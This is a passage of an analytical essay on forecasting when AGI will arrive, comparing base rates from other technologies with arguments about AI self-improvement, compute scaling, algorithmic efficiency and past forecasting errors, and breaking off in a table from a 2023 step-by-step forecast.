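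Experiments need less compute when algorithms improve, and researchers can sometimes learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But small experiments may become less informative as the best models grow. Each increase in computing power may also have made new discoveries easy, and these would run out if the hardware stayed the same. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for this compute bottleneck.

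Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train however quickly its designers think. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. Shorter runs leave less of the gain for making models more capable, so this approach works only if r is comfortably above 1.

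Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over all AI research, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. The wide range is reasonable because their estimates of r include values above and below the threshold. In practice, hardware would probably keep improving, which makes acceleration more likely. Even a short period of acceleration could matter. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow this kind of growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how much progress would come before then.

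#### How much research AI does now

All these calculations start from the point when AI does the whole job. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the shorter research tasks and 35% of the longer ones unaided, up from 23% and 13% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

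Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the increase may reflect a change in what people ask the agents to do. People also still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who ran the main stage of training credited people with every central idea they named. By GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had found key insights. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

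Agents have added a great deal of labour. By October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. The effect on the pace of progress is less obvious. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, they have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

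A difference of about 17% is small compared with an 11-fold increase in agent work, as we would expect if compute or human judgement still limits progress. But the two figures come from different organisations and cover different periods, and work that agents did in October may not appear in finished models for months. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time, which could hold progress back. In the kitchen example, the builder gets a machine that lays tiles in minutes, but the plumber still needs two weeks.

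### When a past regularity stops holding

Self-improvement also raises a doubt about base rates. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for relying on a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. The pattern had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and changed their behaviour, and the pattern shifted. His general point, which economists call the Lucas critique, is that a regularity may fail when someone changes the conditions that produced it.

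Yudkowsky applies this to technology. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart showed computing power still rising at the same rate after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Because engineers produce Moore's law, he argued, much faster engineers should produce a much faster Moore's law.

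In the simplest version of the argument, human engineers double the speed of computers in 18 months. If the engineers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months. Yudkowsky trusts the direction of this argument but not the exact figures. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than people, doing a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. He thinks it would be strange to predict that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip just because human engineers did.

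According to this argument, the historical record can mislead us about AI even if we choose the perfect reference class, because human researchers set the pace of progress for every technology in that record. Once they no longer set the pace, seventy years of AI research may be as poor a guide as the old inflation figures.

Hanson answered, as in the dispute over reference classes, that new concepts should be tested on familiar cases first. A forecaster can always propose a hidden quantity, such as the "difficulty" of chip design, and derive a dramatic result from it. Hanson wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things". He also recalled claims in the 1990s that old economic rules no longer applied to internet companies. His own forecast of much faster growth rests on past growth spurts and on a model in which people run copies of human minds on computers. Yudkowsky objected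 that the model leaves out faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that he did not consider those effects negligible, but that a useful model has to leave things out.

Christiano accepts that AI will improve itself but doubts that this will begin at a particular moment. In the 2021 debate, he suggested that even GPT-3 could eventually improve itself after a few years of work by engineers, if someone kept it running on reliable computers for perhaps billions of years. Each better model would do it sooner. The important threshold is when AI can improve itself faster than the rest of civilisation can improve it. He expects a long series of weaker systems to come first, so researchers would see progress start to depart from the old trend before it departed sharply.

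The Lucas critique is sound. Hanson's demand for tested concepts doesn't remove the problem, because a simple extrapolation also rests on an untested assumption that the causes will stay the same. But the critique only limits when we can use the base rate. At OpenAI, people were still choosing the directions and supplying most of the main ideas in November 2026, so the record of human research is relevant to the period up to now and to whatever remaining work people still lead. Christiano's point also gives forecasters something to look for, since AI's share of research should rise well before it reaches 100%.

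### Arguments that AI is harder than usual

The same test applies to reasons for expecting AI to take longer than other technologies. One is that intelligence consists of many abilities, so there may be no single problem to solve. But an airliner also combines many parts, including engines, wings, brakes and navigation, and Davidson found that dividing AGI into separate parts changed the forecast only modestly. The argument is stronger for AGI because when it arrives depends on the hardest cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's agents are three times as successful at some kinds of research work as at others.

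If AGI cannot arrive until its weakest ability is good enough, it will probably be far better than people at many other things by then. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than human drivers at detecting bicycles before they are safe enough to drive everywhere. But most of these abilities will not appear suddenly, because people can use them before AGI arrives, just as drivers used computers to find routes long before letting computers steer.

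Open-ended work is also hard to score. Developers can train a model by letting it attempt many tasks and rewarding success, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof. No such check exists for whether a research plan is worth two years of someone's time. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but still contain mistakes that people have to correct.

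This argument holds up better than most. The Wrights could see whether their machine flew, and Fermi could measure whether his pile sustained a chain reaction, but managing a company or choosing a research direction has no equally quick and clear measure of success. Cyc's builders had a similar difficulty. The lack of such a measure could weaken the self-improvement loop, because AI might become excellent at making code run faster while still choosing poor projects. But the problem may shrink if skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to other work, or if developers find better ways to grade that work.

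Finally, limited supplies of chips and electricity do not in themselves make AI an exception. Most large technologies have depended on scarce materials, such as uranium and plutonium in the 1940s. The current pace of AI spending is more unusual. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year.

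Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever. If it stayed level, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of 2.9. If chips also stopped improving, it would take 6.3 years. These delays are substantial, but they wouldn't add decades if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms may improve more slowly, though, because better ones come partly from larger experiments. A shortage of chips could therefore slow two of the three sources of growth at once.

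The table shows how each argument does on the test, and whether it bears on duration, scale or suddenness.

| Argument | Does it pass the test? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software costs nothing | No: this is true of every program | Suddenness |
| A small change separates apes from humans | Yes, but the evidence has other explanations | Suddenness |
| Intelligence is one simple algorithm | Only if it is unusually simple even for a simple invention | Scale and suddenness |
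| Small improvements can cross payoff thresholds | No: thresholds caused some of the past jumps | Suddenness |
| AI will overtake people | Partly: few technologies compete with people so widely, but it happens task by task | Suddenness |
| AI will improve itself | Partly: computers already helped design computers, but people led the research | Duration and suddenness |
| Past trends depend on human researchers (the Lucas critique) | Yes, once people no longer set the pace | Duration and suddenness |
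| Intelligence is many abilities | Mostly no: other technologies also had many parts | Duration and scale |
| Open-ended work is hard to score | Mostly yes: most earlier inventions had clearer tests | Duration |
| Chips and power are limited | Mostly no, though spending has grown unusually fast | Duration and scale |

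## Checking both views against how AI has been built since 2012

Researchers have published enough about how they built modern AI to test both views against it. To keep the test fair, we should write down what each view predicts before looking at the results, because people can stretch either one to fit afterwards. Suppose two forecasters had made predictions in 2012, one expecting AI to be an ordinary hard technology and the other expecting an exception:

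| Question | Ordinary hard technology | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Milestones come later than people forecast | Milestones come earlier than people forecast |
| Scale of effort | Teams grow, and each advance costs more than the last | A few people with modest equipment lead the field |
| Suddenness | Steady gains | A few large jumps, each following a new idea |

In 2012, neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings) began to beat other methods by wide margins, more than fifty years after Rosenblatt demonstrated the first simple one.

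### From two graphics cards to 200,000 chips

The early record fits the exception view. In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the best-known contest in image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the right label was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, now called AlexNet, took five to six days to train on two graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games, which sold for about $500 each.

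The three of them had the idea and could also build the system. But like the Wrights, they relied on parts that others had made. Their type of network already existed, and so did ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that people had labelled through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Much of their own contribution was very efficient code for graphics cards, which let them train a much larger network. They correctly predicted that faster graphics cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

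The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took a somewhat larger team. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a translation program that processes all the words of a sentence together instead of one after another, so that chips can do more of the work in parallel. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which would cost about $1,300 at $2 per GPU-hour.

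A footnote to "Attention Is All You Need" lists who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older step-by-step networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main components, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". The other three mostly worked on the software. It took eight people to turn Uszkoreit's proposal into a working system, and they did it at Google, which could afford the tests.

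OpenAI then made transformers much larger. Four people signed its paper on the first GPT model in 2018, and 31 signed the one on GPT-3 in 2020. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 credited more than 200. Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 people for the data alone and more than 18 for the computing infrastructure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

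| System | People credited | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | Six days on two cards worth about $1,000 |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | About $1,300 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | About $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 200 | More than $100 million |

Companies differ in whom they credit, so the number of people credited is only a rough guide to team size. The trend in hardware is clearer. Grok 4 used 200,000 chips, 100,000 times as many as AlexNet, and each was far faster.

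Capital spending has also reached a level that no small group could match. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $90 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. That is more than twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

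### The dispute over what DeepSeek spent

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to break this pattern. It released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and news outlets reported that it cost about $6 million to train. Investors sold shares in American technology companies, partly because they feared that leading AI no longer needed so many expensive chips.

The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's own account of V3, the model on which it built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many, and performed no better. Turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of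 DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said the $6 million figure was wrong as a measure of the model's cost. They estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund that created it had access to about 50,000 advanced GPUs, and that total server spending was about $1.6 billion. The $6 million also excludes the several months a team spent developing one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory during long conversations.

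Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025) defends the number as an honest account of the final run. For each token (a word or part of a word), V3 uses 37 billion of its settings, and each setting needs about six operations. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's chips could do that much computation in the reported time at only about 23% of their top speed, so there is no sign that the company hid a larger run.

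These two accounts are compatible because they cover different costs. DeepSeek had said that its figure excluded earlier research and test runs. The $1.6 billion is nearly 290 times as much, but it overstates the cost of one model because the hedge fund also used the chips for trading and DeepSeek used them to serve customers. The cost of being able to build V3 was somewhere in between, probably much closer to the larger figure.

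DeepSeek had only about 150 employees, which gives some support to the exception view. Its founder said that money had never been the problem, but that American bans on exporting advanced chips to China were. A fairly small team could therefore compete with much larger ones, as long as it had thousands of chips and a rich parent company. A cheap final training run was also less unusual than it seemed, since *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released later in 2025.

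Much smaller groups have also had impressive results, usually by starting from something a large company built. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of its own model's output to teach smaller models to reason, and anyone can do the same with its published answers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists just 1,350 GPU-hours on eight chips for a version of Google's Gemma adapted to South-East Asian languages. People who build on a large company's model can carry out a good idea cheaply, but only after the company has paid to train that model.

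### A few large ideas or many small ones

Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small insights, while Yudkowsky thought ten or so large ones might be enough. We can test these views by asking where gains in efficiency came from. Researchers measure efficiency by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. By one widely cited estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

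Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a model 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but all the changes together made it only 7.9 times as efficient, evidently because some of the savings overlapped.

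The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of the transformer grew with compute. In one comparison, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 gave these estimates:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing the older step-by-step design with the transformer | 352 times |
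| Training on more text relative to the size of the model | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The two largest changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply. That so much came from so few ideas seems to favour Yudkowsky, but only organisations with a lot of compute could get these gains. At 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period.

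The figure of 352 is shaky because Gundlach and colleagues measured the older design only up to about 10^17 operations and extrapolated to more than 10^22, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data, which they didn't test, could explain some of that gap.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) did test it, by training models with different combinations of design and text, using a published model design and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The text improved through many separate steps, such as collecting more web pages, removing duplicates and using trained programs to recognise useful passages. This is much closer to what Hanson expected.

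These models were also small, trained with at most 10^19 operations, and the researchers suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large models. They also argue that better designs may help mainly by letting developers use more chips, rather than by saving compute, because many design changes keep very large training runs from failing or running out of memory.

The largest statistical study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, it attributed 80–90% of the differences in performance to training compute. The compute behind the top models in the data grew about 5,000-fold, while ideas shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. If some of those ideas made larger training runs possible, the study attributes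 to compute part of what the ideas achieved.

They also found that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that got 50% of the test right would get about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. The hard technology view predicts this pattern of steady gains that require rapidly increasing compute.

Performance below the top level has become much easier to reach. The major developers needed 50 times less compute to reach a fixed, fairly low score at the end of the period than at the start, and the reduction is about 8,000 times if we include small developers. A small team can therefore match last year's standard at fairly low cost, even though it can't afford to build this year's best systems.

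More compute does not guarantee an impressive product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that many people found OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. By then, companies were getting large gains from teaching models to reason, a later stage of training that most of the studies above leave out. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also reports signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more than in 2022–2024. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the later stage of training, is that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, but its 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

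### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2023 a blogger who writes as 1a3orn scored the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in their debate. To avoid picking only the best or worst ones, 1a3orn used a single document, the published collection of their posts and later exchanges, and considered only questions on which strong evidence had since appeared. 1a3orn scored the predictions by judging which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

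| Question | Hanson's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| What would come first, AI programs or computer copies of human brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI programs | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became more alike | No | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
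| Would compute matter more than clever algorithms? | Yes | No | Hanson |

1a3orn gave Hanson a slight overall edge, but thought reasonable people could call the debate a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The compute question probably deserves the most weight. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. Someone who believed this would not have expected companies to spend billions on chips.

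Readers disputed several of the scores. Some would have scored the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because companies usually train a new model from scratch instead of reusing the old one. Another reader suggested that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented the transformer if they had been sent modern chips, but might have made quick progress on the computers they had if they had been sent the transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage is modest when compute is scarce, which counts against the second suggestion.

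1a3orn left other questions open, including the dispute over architecture and content. In 2023 the evidence leaned towards Hanson, because the best models depended on human text. DeepSeek has since trained an early version of R1 to reason by rewarding correct answers, without giving it examples of people reasoning. This shifts the evidence somewhat towards Yudkowsky, although that version still started from a model trained on human text.

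It has become harder to judge who was right about how many insights AI needs. Altman described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, which would support Hanson, but the work on efficiency attributes most of the improvement in designs to two changes. The growth in spending since 2023 has strengthened Hanson's case on compute. On balance, his small lead still seems fair, but it comes mostly from side questions. The record so far can't settle the main question of what will happen when AI can improve itself without people.

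### Forecasts that expected progress too late

On timing, the exception view has done much better in mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting tournament on several AI tests, including a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, about the level they had expected for 2025.

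In a larger tournament in 2022, participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among people with excellent records in general forecasting. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The general forecasters' median was ten years too late, even though they had a better record than the specialists on other subjects.

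Research mathematics has followed the same pattern. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 24 years ahead of the forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes another success, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture is a central problem about how well computers can find approximate answers.

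These examples all come from subjects where people can check answers reliably, which is where AI has improved fastest. But in Steinhardt's tournament, image programs improved more slowly than forecasters expected at resisting deliberate attempts to fool them. Driverless cars also arrived years later than predicted. So forecasters seem to have underestimated how unevenly AI would improve, rather than being too cautious in general.

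Heads of leading AI companies have also made predictions, most of which aren't due yet. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected very powerful systems within two to three years, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. By 2030 we'll know whether they were too optimistic, as Simon was.

### Slower results outside the laboratory

AI has changed businesses much less than one might expect from its test scores. Programming is a good place to look because AI is very good at it and companies adopted AI for it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they submitted, and colleagues reversed no larger a share than before.

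More coding may not produce much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase to match. A company that saw both increases would get less than half as many releases from the same amount of coding. Some of the extra work may prove useful later, but some of it may be code that nobody needed.

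National productivity figures show no sign yet of an economy-wide jump. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which put growth at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This doesn't show that AI had no effect, because many other things also affect productivity.

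Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this is normal. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, may have an excellent diagnostic program long before it decides who is responsible when the program is wrong.

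The argument fits the figures on programmers, but slow adoption is only weak evidence that AGI is hard to build. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, which bears more directly on that question. AGI has to be good at both kinds of task, so the proofs of 2026 may make it look closer than it is.

### Which view did better

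The evidence on **duration** is mixed. Researchers have worked towards AGI for seventy years without reaching it, close to the 75-year median for the successful technologies on Davidson's list. Over that whole period, AI looks like an ordinary hard technology. But since 2012 it has repeatedly passed milestones in mathematics years before specialists expected, and the hard technology view did not predict that.

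The hard technology view was much more accurate about **scale of effort**. Three people led the field in 2012 and eight invented its most important design in 2017, but building the best systems now takes billions of dollars. DeepSeek shows that staff can stay fairly small, so the view was more accurate about money than about people. The exception view was partly right about ideas, since some of the most valuable ones came from very small groups, as the idea of the nuclear chain reaction did.

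The hard technology view has also been more accurate about **suddenness**, at least for AI's general ability. Individual skills have sometimes improved abruptly. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a test of difficult science questions, and in late 2024 o1 did about as well as people with doctorates in the subject. But the transformer shows that a big idea doesn't always cause a big jump. When it appeared, it beat the best earlier translation programs by a useful but modest margin, and its advantage grew over several years as companies used more compute.

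All of this evidence comes from one family of methods, and those methods may need so much compute partly because developers had so much of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked harder for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories do now. The cost of today's models therefore doesn't show how much compute a different method would need, such as the brain-like one Byrnes expects. But the most successful method so far did become expensive within a few years of its invention, even though the first version ran on eight chips.

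## Combining the base rate and the arguments in one estimate

If each year of research counts as one trial, the record of other technologies gives AGI about a 2.6% chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036. *Gears Level & Policy Level*, an essay about forecasting, argues that a base rate should be a starting point, but that people who use base rates tend to go no further. There are two main ways to continue from the base rate.

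### Averaging several classes, then adjusting

Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* illustrates one of them with the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A visitor to San Francisco has online reviews, a friend's opinion and the knowledge that they usually enjoy Asian food. They weight each by how well it tends to predict their enjoyment, and settle on a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives them a berry that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. No review covers this, so they adjust their forecast of how much they will enjoy the meal by thinking about how taste works.

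For AGI, the first step is to average several reference classes. Davidson's best guess for ambitious scientific goals gives the 2.6%. His class of technologies that transformed society gives 4.8%, if we use the upper limit he derived from it. Mathematical conjectures, with a steady 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year, give 5.7%. If the scientific goals get half the weight and the other two classes a quarter each, the average is

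0.5 × 2.6% + 0.25 × 4.8% + 0.25 × 5.7% ≈ 3.9%.

Other weights would make little difference, because the three figures are close together.

There is no formula for the adjustment. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives an example in which a forecaster corrects the output of a computer model. In January 2026 the forecaster expected AI at roughly the level of AGI to arrive 1.5 years earlier than the model's output implied, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Other people can dispute an adjustment like this because it has a stated size and reason.

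Muehlhauser thinks detailed reasoning works best when we understand a mechanism well and know of few similar cases. His example is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades and then stopped in about 2004. Anyone extending the trend would have missed this, while engineers who understood heat and energy use could foresee the problem. However, a researcher who later checked the industry's forecasts found warnings that progress might stall but no predictions that it would.

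### Multiplying the odds

The other way is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 2.6% is 10 chances in 379, or odds of 10 to 369. To take account of a piece of evidence, we multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
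|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2 to 369 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10 to 369 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 50 to 369 | 12% |
| 20 | 200 to 369 | 35% |
| 100 | 1,000 to 369 | 73% |

These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody can measure the right one. The result also depends on the first-trial probability. If that is 1/100 instead of 1/300, the starting chance is 5.6%, and a ratio of 20 raises it to 54%.

To defend a ratio, a forecaster has to estimate two probabilities and explain both. Take, for example, the best-known chart of AI progress, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It shows the length of software task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that this length had doubled every four months since mid-2024, and that by July 2026 the best models often completed tasks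 of 12 to 24 hours. A forecaster might expect such growth in 60% of the futures where AGI arrives by 2036 and in 12% of the others, a ratio of 5.

Wiblin gives several reasons to think the 12% is too low. The tasks are mostly well-specified programming, which AI is better at than almost any other work. The people in the comparison had never seen the code, and an employee who knew it might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If the forecaster raises the 12% to 30% for these reasons, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 12% to 5%.

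It is easy to exaggerate a ratio by forgetting that "not by 2036" includes 2037. Today's AI would be very surprising if AGI were two centuries away, but much less so if it were twenty years away. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as it is if AGI arrives after 2076 or never, but only twice as probable as it is if AGI arrives in between. Davidson's formula supplies the starting figures:

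| When AGI arrives | Starting chance | Relative probability of the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 100 | 32% |
| 2037 to 2076 | 9.3% | 50 | 57% |
| Later or never | 88.1% | 1 | 11% |

Evidence that seems to warrant a likelihood ratio of 100 warrants only about 18 on the question of whether AGI will arrive within ten years. It supports arrival within fifty years much more strongly than arrival within ten.

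Bayes' rule works better when there is a definite observation, such as a test result, and we can estimate how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Averaging and adjusting works better when several reference classes seem relevant, or when we know about a change in the mechanism itself, as in the berry example. The self-improvement argument is partly about such a change, because AI that did all the research would change the process that produced the historical record. A forecaster can also use both methods, averaging the classes to get a starting probability and then updating its odds with Bayes' rule.

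### Why two careful people can disagree

Suppose an engineer and an auditor both start from 2.6%. They agree that AI has proved famous theorems years earlier than specialists expected, and that none of the models Hong tested in November 2026 met the standard for an employee at Epoch AI.

The engineer thinks the proofs would be very unlikely if AGI were far off, and gives them a ratio of 20. The engineer also expects early systems to be uneven, and so gives the poor office work a ratio of 0.8. The product is 16, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 30%. The auditor gives the proofs a ratio of 6, because computers can check proofs and most work can't be checked that way. The auditor would expect models to manage ordinary office work by now if AGI were close, and so gives the poor office work a ratio of 1/3. The product is 2, which makes the chance 5%.

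The two disagree about how well skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to other work, which is something they can investigate. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or ignored a fact. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing like this, people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates instead of joining a side. As an example of how far opinion can move, the essay reports that the average predicted wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

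### Four errors and how to spot them

Rising compute is easy to count twice. Suppose someone starts from the 15% that Davidson got by counting increases in compute as trials, then triples the odds because training runs have become so large. They get 35%, though the 15% already accounts for the growth in compute. A forecaster can catch this error by removing one fact and checking whether two numbers in the calculation have to change.

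We can also mistake arguments for independent ones when knowing one would have helped us predict the next. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, then proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. If each result gets a ratio of 5, together they multiply the odds by 125 and raise the estimate from 2.6% to 77%. But all three came from the same growing skill at mathematics, so anyone who knew about the first would have been less surprised by the others. Ratios of 5, 1.5 and 1.2 would be more sensible, and they raise the estimate to about 20%.

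Some arguments are already reflected in the base rate. For example, talented people with large budgets are working on AI, but the same was true of fusion. You can recognize these arguments because they sound just as convincing with "fusion" in place of "AI".

The last error is to let a vivid story replace the starting figure. Wiblin describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy compared them to a powerful alien tool. Both impressions came from real experience, but a forecaster who followed them would have gone from one extreme to the other in two months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists trusting surface impressiveness as a common mistake.

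We can recognise this error when the answer stays the same even though the base rate changes. Someone who reads a gripping scenario and says "60%" would probably have said so whether the base rate was 2.6% or 0.3%. Getting from 2.6% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of about 55, so this person should be able to name something they have seen that is 55 times more probable if AGI is near than if it is not.

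### A worked case: ten steps and a forecast of 0.4%

Some forecasters break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, instead of starting from a base rate. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a competition run by Open Philanthropy. Each probability in the paper is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

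| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress was promising, but driving and radiology had proved harder than expected |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | People learn many skills through years of practice, one attempt after another |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Matching the brain's computation would have cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023 |
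| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots were improving but still far worse than human bodies |
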